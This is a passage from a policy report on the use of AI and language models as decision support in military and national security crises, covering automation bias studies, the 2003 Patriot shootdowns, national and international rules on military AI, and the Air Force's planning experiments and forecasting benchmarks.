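| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
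| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with some background in AI were the most likely to change their answers, and those with the most background were generally the least likely. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. If they are right, a short course could make an official who distrusts AI overconfident in it.

The study is weaker evidence about training than it looks. None of the participants were trained, and people who already know about AI differ from others in many other ways. Changing an answer can also mean correcting a mistake, so a low rate of changed answers is not always a sign of good judgement. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the figure for the highest level of knowledge rests on very few people.

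Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which ChatGPT users who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance more. Training may therefore raise people's confidence faster than their skill, which is another reason to measure what they do after a course.

Future officers did better than civilians on the aircraft task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. When an AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for civilians.

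West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but the researchers say they cannot prove that this training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. The two surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT came out between them. Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for civilians, when guessing would have scored 50%. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. AI background had no significant effect, which suggests that something other than knowledge of AI protected the cadets.

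Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often. But judging by the number of rounds they counted, this figure appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is a poor measure of distrust of AI.

One difference between cadets and civilians suggests that training could teach officials to consider how well a model has been tested, for example by asking whether anyone has tested it on the question at hand. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

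### Practising with planted errors

Expertise in the subject gives people some protection against wrong suggestions from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced ones' fell from 80% to 20%.

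Staff who use a good model every day will see far more than ten correct answers in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when their system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Instructors should therefore plant errors at unpredictable times after staff have grown used to a model. If instructors tell staff that a test contains an error, the test will show only how well staff search for errors they expect.

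The planted errors should resemble the ones that matter in a crisis, such as an invented number, a missing "possibly" or a report left out of the summary. Staff should see the correction soon afterwards, with the report that would have exposed the error. Instructors also need to remove every altered paper at the end, because test data can easily reach people who think it is real, as happened at NORAD in 1979.

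An exercise can also reveal bad working habits. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study of 77 people whose model had received plausible false information. Those who over-relied on the model often copied whole paragraphs and skipped understanding the task, while those who relied on it less read the task carefully first. The study does not show that teaching people to read the task carefully first would stop them over-relying on the model, but an agency could find out by training half of its offices and testing all of them a week later and again after six months.

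Leaders need different practice because they usually read a paper without seeing the model. In a rehearsal, organisers could give a president a staff paper with one false claim and give a junior analyst the report that disproves it. The analyst may stay silent, which an expert at Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop predicted would happen with an impressive AI in the room. The president would then learn to ask who disagrees and what nobody has checked. A private session would probably work better than a large one, because a leader fooled in front of the whole staff may not agree to another rehearsal.

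### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Training had taught Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to trust their system too much. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* recounts how Patriot batteries, which use radar and missiles to shoot down attacking missiles and aircraft, destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three aircrew died. The system had misclassified one aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

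The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, when a crew would have no time to examine each target. But in 30 days the Patriots faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

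When real attacks are rare, a system that is almost always right about ordinary aircraft can still be wrong in a large share of its alarms. The Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights amount to about one in 20,000, a rate that might look excellent in a test. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of the Patriot's engagements, which is consistent with two mistakes and nine real missiles. Staff who use a model to look for signs of war need to learn about this problem, because most troop movements do not lead to war.

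Operators had also lost skills they needed. For 12 years the Army had trained them to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and their ability to track aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The board blamed equipment as well as operators. The radio system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and some batteries had poor communications even with their own headquarters, so a crew in doubt had little else to consult. Many training exercises had already exposed the fault in the identification system, but nobody had fixed it. Exercises with language models would also be wasted if no one acted on the results.

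The laboratory's team recommended giving operators more effective control and reconsidering how much expertise a crew needs, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The board also called for changes to the software and displays as well as the training. Teaching operators to distrust their systems in general would have been a poor remedy. Kahn and colleagues describe how the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

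### Who has to take the training?

In section 5(c) of NSPM-11, the White House ordered the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum" by 3 October 2026. It must teach "relevant personnel" to use AI in line with the applicable guidance, and keep them up to date on what the newest systems can and cannot do. By early December there was no public sign of the curriculum, or of much of the guidance it is supposed to teach.

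NSPM-11 does not define who counts as relevant. The Pentagon would have trouble listing even its own specialists, since GAO found that it had not finished identifying its AI workforce. The memorandum also refers to training people to "employ AI systems", which clearly covers an analyst who asks a model for a summary but may not cover a general who only reads the summary.

The Pentagon has made AI a "fundamental requirement" of training for its cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*), but those staff protect networks and do not usually write crisis papers. Outsiders may find it harder to learn what other staff are taught. Experts have urged the Pentagon's central AI office to publish more, as it did before it was recently renamed (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered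 rebrand*).

No published rule appears to require a president, a minister or their closest advisers to take such training. NSPM-11 applies the curriculum to a "national security enterprise" made up of departments and agencies. The president is not an agency, and it is unclear whether National Security Council staff count as part of one. Under a 2023 political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, states should train personnel who "use or approve the use" of such AI. This could cover a defence minister who approves a system, but probably not one who reads a paper that a model helped to write. The declaration is also not legally binding.

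Hughes and colleagues propose an expert briefing before high-stakes meetings, which may be more realistic because it is hard to make a president attend a course. The briefing would take a few minutes and come just before the decision, leaving little time to forget it. General warnings have worked badly, so the briefer should point to particular claims rather than say that AI makes mistakes. For example, the briefer could say that the figure of 12 bombers came from a model and that nobody has found it in a report.

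## What have other governments and international agreements adopted?

British defence staff have a published duty to tell a commander when a model helped to write a paper, but most American military staff do not. Few other governments have published rules this specific about AI advice, and the international agreements that cover it are voluntary.

### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The British duty comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). The directive applies to all the ministry's military and civilian staff. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. The directive is internal policy, so the ministry can change it without asking Parliament.

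The directive covers decision support as well as weapons. Its examples include software that develops courses of action, which is what a language model does when an officer asks it for options. The directive warns that believable but incorrect output from language models may mislead people into poor decisions. Staff must clearly state when they have used AI to produce a document. When an AI system gives advice, staff should identify other sources of information so that they can judge how much the AI is influencing the user.

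If a British headquarters asks a model for three ways to respond to a blockade, the staff must label the resulting paper, but the directive only recommends that they search for other sources. The label can also be vague. The one in the directive's own foreword says that an "AI/Human partnership" helped to produce the foreword and cover page, but doesn't name the model or specify which sentences it wrote.

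Common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot are exempt if the material they produce carries little risk, so using Copilot to summarize routine reports for an officer is probably exempt. The same summary could suddenly become risky if a crisis began, and someone would have to notice that the exemption no longer applied.

Each use of AI receives an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve it. The armed services and other large parts of the ministry can approve minor and moderate risks themselves. Major risks go to a defence-wide oversight body, and uses with the two highest ratings go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it until it has been reviewed at the right level.

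The ministry admits that it does not yet meet its own directive. In a cover note, it calls the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

Each major organisation in the ministry must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement, backed by evidence that auditors could examine, but these statements are internal. The ministry also published a progress report in 2025, by which time every major organisation had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The public can confirm that these posts exist, but not how many staff papers carried the label.

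The directive also does not bind the Cabinet Office, where the Joint Intelligence Organisation prepares assessments for ministers. An official there could summarise a labelled defence paper and leave out the label without breaching JSP 936. American rules similarly bind the agencies but not the president's own staff.

### NATO, France, Israel, China and the EU

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use for AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles apply to military AI in general, so they cover decision support. But they are political commitments, and each member carries them out in its own way. For example, to meet the traceability principle, one headquarters might log every prompt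 while another keeps only the name of the model. There seems to be no public record of how well any member has carried out the principles.

France is quickly adopting language models for military work. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes framework agreements with the French company Mistral for models and software. A defence AI agency created in 2024 oversees the work, which starts with maritime surveillance and is due to extend to intelligence. The study warns of over-reliance on AI decision support where standards for auditing, testing and oversight are unclear. France appears to have published no equivalent of the British directive, although its forces may have internal rules.

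Israel's publicly known rules concern targets. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) cites a Guardian report that Israel used AI to identify 37,000 Hamas targets. In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli military said its directives require analysts to check independently that an identified target meets the legal definition. This rule covers decision support and presumably binds the analysts. But the directives are secret, and checking individual targets would not catch a mistaken assessment that an enemy was about to attack.

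China's public statements are mostly diplomatic. In a 2021 position paper, it urged governments to use restraint with military AI and to keep weapons under human control. Grantland and colleagues describe Chinese work on drone swarms and a combat vehicle that uses DeepSeek's AI, but cite no rule on AI advice to commanders. Their not citing one is weak evidence that no rule exists, because the Chinese military could have strict internal orders that a student study would not find.

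The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The act would not apply, for example, to a system built only for crisis advice and used by the French president's aides. A developer that also sells its model to civilians still has duties under the act for those sales. A defence ministry might therefore benefit from safety testing that the act prompted, but the act would not require anyone to test the model on intelligence reports.

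| Rule or policy | Binding? | Does it cover AI advice? | Can outsiders see compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's JSP 936 | Yes, on defence staff | Yes | Partly, through a public progress report |
| NATO's principles | No | Yes, in general terms | Very little |
| France's defence AI policy | No published rule apparent | Unclear | No |
| Israel's military directives | Presumably, on analysts | Yes, for targets | No |
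| China's position paper | No | It concentrates on weapons | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Not for exclusively military or national security use | Not applicable |

### The 2023 Political Declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Few governments endorsed the first version. The State Department revised it that November and dropped a passage on nuclear command. Palayer and Bruun explain that it did so because some governments thought the passage would legitimise nuclear weapons. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration.

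The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains ten measures. It covers advice, because its description of AI includes machines "generating recommendations". A Pentagon news story reprinted in Defense and Munitions also counts decision support for defence leaders at all levels as military AI. Under the declaration, governments should provide training against automation bias, give each system a well-defined use, test it rigorously for that use, and have senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences. They should also let their own defence personnel audit each system's data sources and documentation.

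The declaration is not legally binding and does not cover labelling AI-written text. Endorsing governments promise to "release appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but each government decides what is appropriate. One could keep the promise by publishing a list of principles, without revealing whether it had ever rejected a model.

In March 2024, representatives of 46 governments that had endorsed the declaration and 14 observer countries met outside Washington, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push for safer* (2024). They formed working groups on testing, accountability and oversight. By February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* described the declaration's work to help other countries build expertise as "previously done".

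### The REAIM summits

In 2023, the Netherlands began a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Governments, companies, academics and campaigners attend. Each summit has produced a voluntary text.

| Text | States endorsing | Major powers missing |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by the end of 2024 | China, Russia, India and Israel, as of March 2024 |
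| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50, or about 60, depending on the source | Russia and Israel, among others |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | 63 | China, India, Israel and Russia, which was not invited |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 on Spain's list | United States, China, Russia, India and Israel |

Endorsements fell steeply in 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states that attended endorsed the text at the summit, though the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45. For the first time, neither the United States nor China endorsed it, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported delegates saying that uncertainty about US-European relations had made some governments hesitant to sign. An analyst quoted in Geopolitechs'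 *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* thinks China objected to vague terms such as "responsible use" and feared that the framework would entrench Western technological dominance.

The governments that stayed away rejected a fairly mild text. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* says that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", which has the same weakness as American promises of a human in the loop. The text is more useful where it calls for audit trails, incident reporting and tests tied to defined uses. It also recommends training for people in the chain of command as well as operators, so it applies more clearly than NSPM-11 to leaders who only read AI-assisted papers.

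Most governments are willing to discuss military AI. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on it with 159 votes in favour, five abstentions, and only Russia and North Korea against. The resolution was easy to support because it mainly invited governments to keep talking and share good practices. A follow-up in 2025 called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) found that participants in many such discussions in 2025 were still agreeing on terms and identifying concerns.

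### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI. His main worry was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

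The Compact would have four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

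All this is aimed at the companies that build AI, and the announcement does not mention military use. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies could still benefit. If a developer had to report that a new version invents figures when it summarises long documents, an agency that used the model could recheck its recent papers. But the four guardrails would not require the agency to recheck them, or to tell a leader which claims came from the model. Human control in the Compact means stopping AI from escaping human direction, but a leader can be fully in charge during a crisis and still act on a model's mistake.

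The United States, China, Russia and India all belong to the G20, which gives it an advantage over the REAIM summits but also makes agreement harder. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Politico report of 4 December, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Britain has chosen to seek an international agreement before passing its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks are slow, its domestic rules could be delayed.

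### What governments could tell one another

*Pathways to Action* recommends incident reporting only within each country. Between countries, it suggests voluntary exchanges of policies and risk-assessment methods, joint tabletop exercises, visits and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. All of these could cover AI advice.

Notifying other governments of incidents would be most useful between allies. Suppose two allied headquarters use the same model, and one finds that since an update the model has been describing unconfirmed troop movements as confirmed. A notice with the version number and a few invented examples would let the other headquarters check its own papers that day. According to the German technology site heise, the expert commission attached to REAIM also saw value in databases of systems' risks and side effects. But *Pathways to Action* left out the commission's proposals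 for a central network of experts and a permanent forum for talks, either of which could have run such a database.

A government is much less likely to send a notice to a rival, because the notice would reveal which model it relies on and how to fool that model. Rivals have discussed accidents before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea, and their navies met every year to review incidents. But both sides can see a near-collision. If a false summary leads one government to move troops, its rival can see the troops but not the error that sent them. The government that made the mistake would have to admit it, probably over a hotline while its officials were still working out what had happened.

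Exchanges on doctrine would require less candour. A government could announce that it will not move forces in response to an AI-written warning until a person has read the original reports. Its rival couldn't verify this, but would at least know what to ask about in a crisis. Officers from both countries could also practise together in a tabletop exercise, without needing to reveal their real systems. Each side would receive a fabricated AI summary saying that the other had mobilised, and would have to find out whether it was true before a deadline.

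Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to take the lead through REAIM whether or not Washington and Beijing take part. This is probably the most realistic course for now, though RSIS doubts there will be a fourth REAIM summit. Their leadership would do little in a crisis over Taiwan, or in one between India and Pakistan, of which only Pakistan endorsed the 2026 text. But Greece and Turkey, whose forces have confronted each other in the Aegean several times, both endorsed it and could try a joint exercise without waiting for the great powers.

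## Would restrictions cost a country its decision advantage?

Decision advantage is the military benefit of understanding a situation and acting on it faster or better than an opponent. A government that limits its own use of AI may fear losing this advantage to rivals that stay outside the main agreements. That fear is well founded for some kinds of work. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, 97% of the best AI tool's battle plans were usable, compared with 48% of the human planners' plans, and the AI tools took under a minute. There is much less evidence of a similar gain in decisions about whether to fight. Some safeguards also take almost no time.

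### The case for fewer limits

Suppose two governments are watching the same troop movements. One gives its leader an options paper after an hour, while the other takes six hours because its staff must compare several models and check every claim. By the time the second leader reads the paper, the opponent may have closed a strait that the paper assumes is open.

Defense Secretary Hegseth writes in his January 2026 strategy that military AI will be a race, "and therefore speed wins", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's central AI office, thinks the department has long used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano. In NSPM-11, the White House says that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. If so, they do not lose time to safeguards.

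Besides speed, the case for using language models rests on the volume of information in a crisis. There are more reports than people can read, and tired people forget what they have read. *Large Language Models Are What We Make of Them* (Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds, 2024) urges governments to stop worrying about killer robots and build tools for staff who are already overwhelmed by information. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited an AI tool with saving "a lot of aircraft" in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

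The harm a restriction causes is also easy to overlook. If a rule keeps a model away from 3,000 reports and the staff miss the one that matters, nobody may ever learn that the model would have found it. By contrast, investigators will probably find the mistake when a commander acts on a model's report of a brigade that doesn't exist.

Strict rules could also drive staff to unapproved tools. An officer who finds the official model slow or outdated can ask a private chatbot instead, and the government then loses both the security protections and the log of the exchange. In NSPM-11, the White House orders agencies to close the "capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, though it does not explicitly mention this danger.

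### What is known about rivals

NSPM-11 contains no evidence for its claim about competitors. The claim may be true, but China's and Russia's internal rules on AI advice are largely secret, and a lack of published rules doesn't mean their officers are unrestricted. The White House evidently wants to know more, because the memorandum also instructs the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting intelligence on how other countries use and govern AI.

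A rival that used language models without restrictions would gain an advantage only if their advice were good. If a model presented an unconfirmed mobilisation as fact, the rival might respond sooner to something that had not happened, which would be dangerous for everyone, including the rival. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a related concern among debate participants that American strategy assumes a lead in technology will automatically become a military one.

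### The Air Force's planning experiments

The best public evidence on speed comes from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In three experiments in 2025, software teams built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' output with that of military personnel.

| Experiment | Human planners | AI tools | Quality of the AI plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Not given | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
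| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | On par with people, according to the Air Force, but some would not have worked |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes; 48% usable | Under a minute | 97% usable for the best tool |

In DASH-2, the tools had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. They produced plans about 400 times as fast as people did, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all the plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and it takes an expert to notice them. Claude blamed the schedule, which gave the teams two weeks to write their software.

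The official account is more favorable. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people and that, in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be right, since the human plans may have contained just as many errors.

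Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of those 300 would be faulty. A planner who spent one minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours to find the faulty ones. Generating more options therefore helps only if software can reliably discard the bad ones or the commander needs just a few options.

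DASH-3 produced the most impressive result. American, British and Canadian personnel had an hour to work on a set of unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a broken-down Navy vessel that was drifting. A plan picked at random would have had a 52% chance of being bad if it came from the human planners and a 3% chance if it came from the best tool. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the organisers saw no invented facts.

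The comparison favoured the software in several ways. The Air Force compared the best of several tools with the human participants as a group, and its published figures do not include an average for all the tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, described other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet in the briefing package beforehand so that its software could read them.

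Weather was also largely missing. The simulation could not model it fully, so people added events such as airfield closures by hand. This matters because Claude had used weather as the example of what the tools got wrong in the previous experiment. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Still, the results support the argument about human error. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents, and people often forgot or misremembered their contents under pressure. Experienced planners working with familiar data would probably have done better than 48%, but real crises also bring unfamiliar problems, and the staff on duty are not always the most experienced.

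The Air Force continued the series in September 2026 with an experiment that put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew, Edwards (2026) reports in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The laboratory's lead for the experiment said that a well-designed team of people and machines frees operators to think about other things.

### From a battle plan to a decision on war

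In the drifting-ship problem, the planners knew their aim was to protect the ship, and they had data on how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given threat. An evaluator could therefore check whether the aircraft had enough fuel and whether the weapons suited the targets.

A president would instead have to decide whether to send anyone at all. The ship might be bait, or the opponent might mistake a rescue for an attack. A plan could meet every test of "tactical validity" and still start a war that neither government wanted. No table in a briefing package gives the probability that an opponent will back down, and experts may disagree about the right choice even after the crisis is over.

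DASH therefore shows that software can quickly turn a leader's decision into workable military plans, at least when people have prepared the data. That could help a leader indirectly. For example, if planners can find out within minutes that a rescue is impossible before dark, the leader does not have to spend an hour debating it. But the experiments did not test whether AI improves leaders' judgement about what to attempt.

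### Can models forecast what an opponent will do?

Forecasting is closer to that judgement, and models now do it about as well as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which software bots and expert forecasters predict the same events. It scores the ten best bots as a team against ten experts. A score of zero means the teams tied, and a negative score means the experts won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. A gap as small as the last one would usually arise by chance between equally good teams.

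Four of the ten experts still beat every bot in the summer tournament. Good bots came close to the experts, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the margin of error for the −1.25 score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been the better one.

A second comparison points the same way. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and statistically estimated how well the superforecasters would have done since.

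Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that those people mostly worked alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and make updates. It adds that many of the questions, such as whether one footballer will outscore another, are unlike those that decision-makers ask. Both points are sound, despite the company's commercial interest. Its claim that Metaculus's experts win by a large margin is out of date, judging by the two 2026 tournaments.

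Another objection is that the systems may be copying prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no forecaster on the benchmark had clearly beaten the price it was given. That included the superforecasters, so the finding doesn't favor people over machines. But a market price can't reflect what only a few intelligence officers know, so in a crisis, a system that relies on prices would lose much of its skill on the most secret questions.

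In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested language models on the war with Iran, which began after the models' training data ended. At each of 11 turning points between 27 February and 6 March, they gave the models only the news published by then and asked what would happen next. The models often reasoned well about military pressures and incentives, a clear advance on 2024, when Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds wrote that language models could not reason strategically. But the models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals among several governments, and they at first predicted that the fighting would be contained quickly.

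A leader who shared that expectation on the first day might have prepared for a short war. Human analysts may have made the same mistake; Li and colleagues set out to study the models' reasoning, not to compare the models with people.

Forecasting tournaments can't measure how accurately a model compares a leader's options. A leader wants to know whether the opponent will attack if the country mobilises, and whether it will attack if the country doesn't. The country can take only one of these options, so the forecast for the other can't be scored. A good record on ordinary questions is a reason to consider a model's forecast, but it can't establish that the model is right about which option is safer.

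Even so, these results count against a blanket ban on models in intelligence analysis. Few governments have ten expert forecasters on duty at 3 a.m., but a model can give a probability within minutes. The results give no reason to skip checking that probability, especially since different models tend to make the same forecasting errors.

### Will staff go around the rules?

GenAI.mil is now the Pentagon's only approved AI platform, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. This gives staff who dislike its models a reason to use unapproved tools, though there seems to be no public count of how many do. The platform's 2 million weekly users show that people will use a decent approved tool, but some of them may also use a private one.

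The danger is real, but it is more a reason to provide good official models than to accept weak safeguards. Officers have little reason to avoid a system that keeps a log automatically, but they might well avoid one that requires a colonel's signature for every summary. Agencies could therefore limit the burdensome checks to papers that reach a decision-maker.

### Is analysis the bottleneck?

Faster advice shortens a decision only if people are waiting for the advice. Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how staff produce a plan they can carry out. Suppose each step takes 19 minutes, so the whole process takes a little over four hours. Cutting the time to write courses of action to one minute would save 18 minutes, or about 7%.

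Supporters can reasonably answer that developers could also write tools for the other 12 steps, as Breaking Defense points out. If each step took a minute, the plan would be ready in 13 minutes. Some delays would remain, because a leader still has to consult allies, hear from lawyers and decide what the country is willing to risk. An AI adviser could even add to the delay, as Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop suggested.

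How much advantage a country would lose by restricting language models depends on the decision. A crew defending a ship against missiles lacks analysis and benefits from every second saved. A cabinet deciding whether to join a war more often lacks agreement, or facts that nobody has collected yet, such as images from the next satellite pass. Summarizing reports faster would not make those images available sooner.

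### Less time for diplomacy?

If both sides speed up, diplomats may have too little time to act. Suppose two governments exchange four messages, and each takes 12 hours to analyse a message before its next move. The exchange lasts 48 hours. If AI cuts the analysis to two hours on both sides, the exchange lasts eight hours, which may be too short to arrange a meeting or bring in a mediator.

One country's restraint can preserve much of the time in an exchange even if its rival still moves quickly, which partly answers critics who say that restrictions on one side would not restore the lost time. If one government takes two hours and the other keeps to 12, the exchange lasts 28 hours. This works as long as the faster side waits for an answer. If it uses the delay to seize an island, the slower government has lost more than it gained.

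The evidence is limited. Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds describe a CSIS wargame between two nuclear-armed rivals in which players were given different information about the other side's AI. This information made no significant difference to how they judged the risk of escalation. Some players increased surveillance to make up for what they did not know, then used diplomacy to signal that they meant no harm. This suggests that people can adapt to a rival's AI, but the game did not test what happens when both sides have less time.

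Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to talk to the other side. As with nuclear warnings, this would happen only if their procedures set aside the saved hours for talks.

### Do safeguards speed up adoption?

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thought that speed and safety were compatible. When he presented NSM-25 in October 2024, he said that "uncertainty breeds caution" and argued that agencies are slower to try systems they don't trust, according to GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI*. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency also calls the conflict between safety and performance a false dichotomy, and asks the Pentagon to accredit models for specific uses instead of declaring them safe in general.

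There is some evidence for this view. The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that their AI adviser had passed extensive tests. But people also come to trust a tool just by using it. Operators who began as sceptics grew more confident during the DASH-3 experiment. One lieutenant said that some outputs were only "about 80% solutions" but had still increased her trust. Agencies apparently need safeguards to help staff trust the tools that deserve it, rather than to get staff to adopt AI.

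The view also overlooks some real drawbacks. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that faster adoption has usually meant less accountability, and vice versa, and that NSPM-11 relies on achieving both at once instead of making safety a condition of adoption. Tests also go out of date. Sullivan himself warned, in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), that a given use of AI could look fundamentally different six weeks later. An agency that took six months to test a model would always be using an old one.

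Testing delays the adoption of a new model, but it does not delay a paper during a crisis, because staff use a model the agency has already approved. Critics of restrictions often treat these two kinds of delay as the same when they talk about "speed". A country that adopts a model two months late could lose some ground without responding any more slowly in an emergency.

### What each safeguard costs in time

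The times below are rough estimates that assume an analyst needs ten minutes to check a claim against its source and five minutes to read a report.

| Safeguard | Delay to one paper | Crisis lasting minutes | Crisis lasting days | Crisis lasting weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic log | Seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label listing unchecked claims | 1–2 minutes | A one-line version | Yes | Yes |
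| Analyst's own judgement recorded first | About 5 minutes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second model | About 5 minutes to run; up to several hours to settle disagreements | No | For the main questions | Yes |
| Source check of the three most important claims | 10 minutes with three people, 30 with one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human-only review of 300 reports | About 5 hours with five people | No | For the main decision | Yes |
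| Tests of the full system, and training | None, if finished beforehand | Beforehand only | Beforehand only | Can be repeated |
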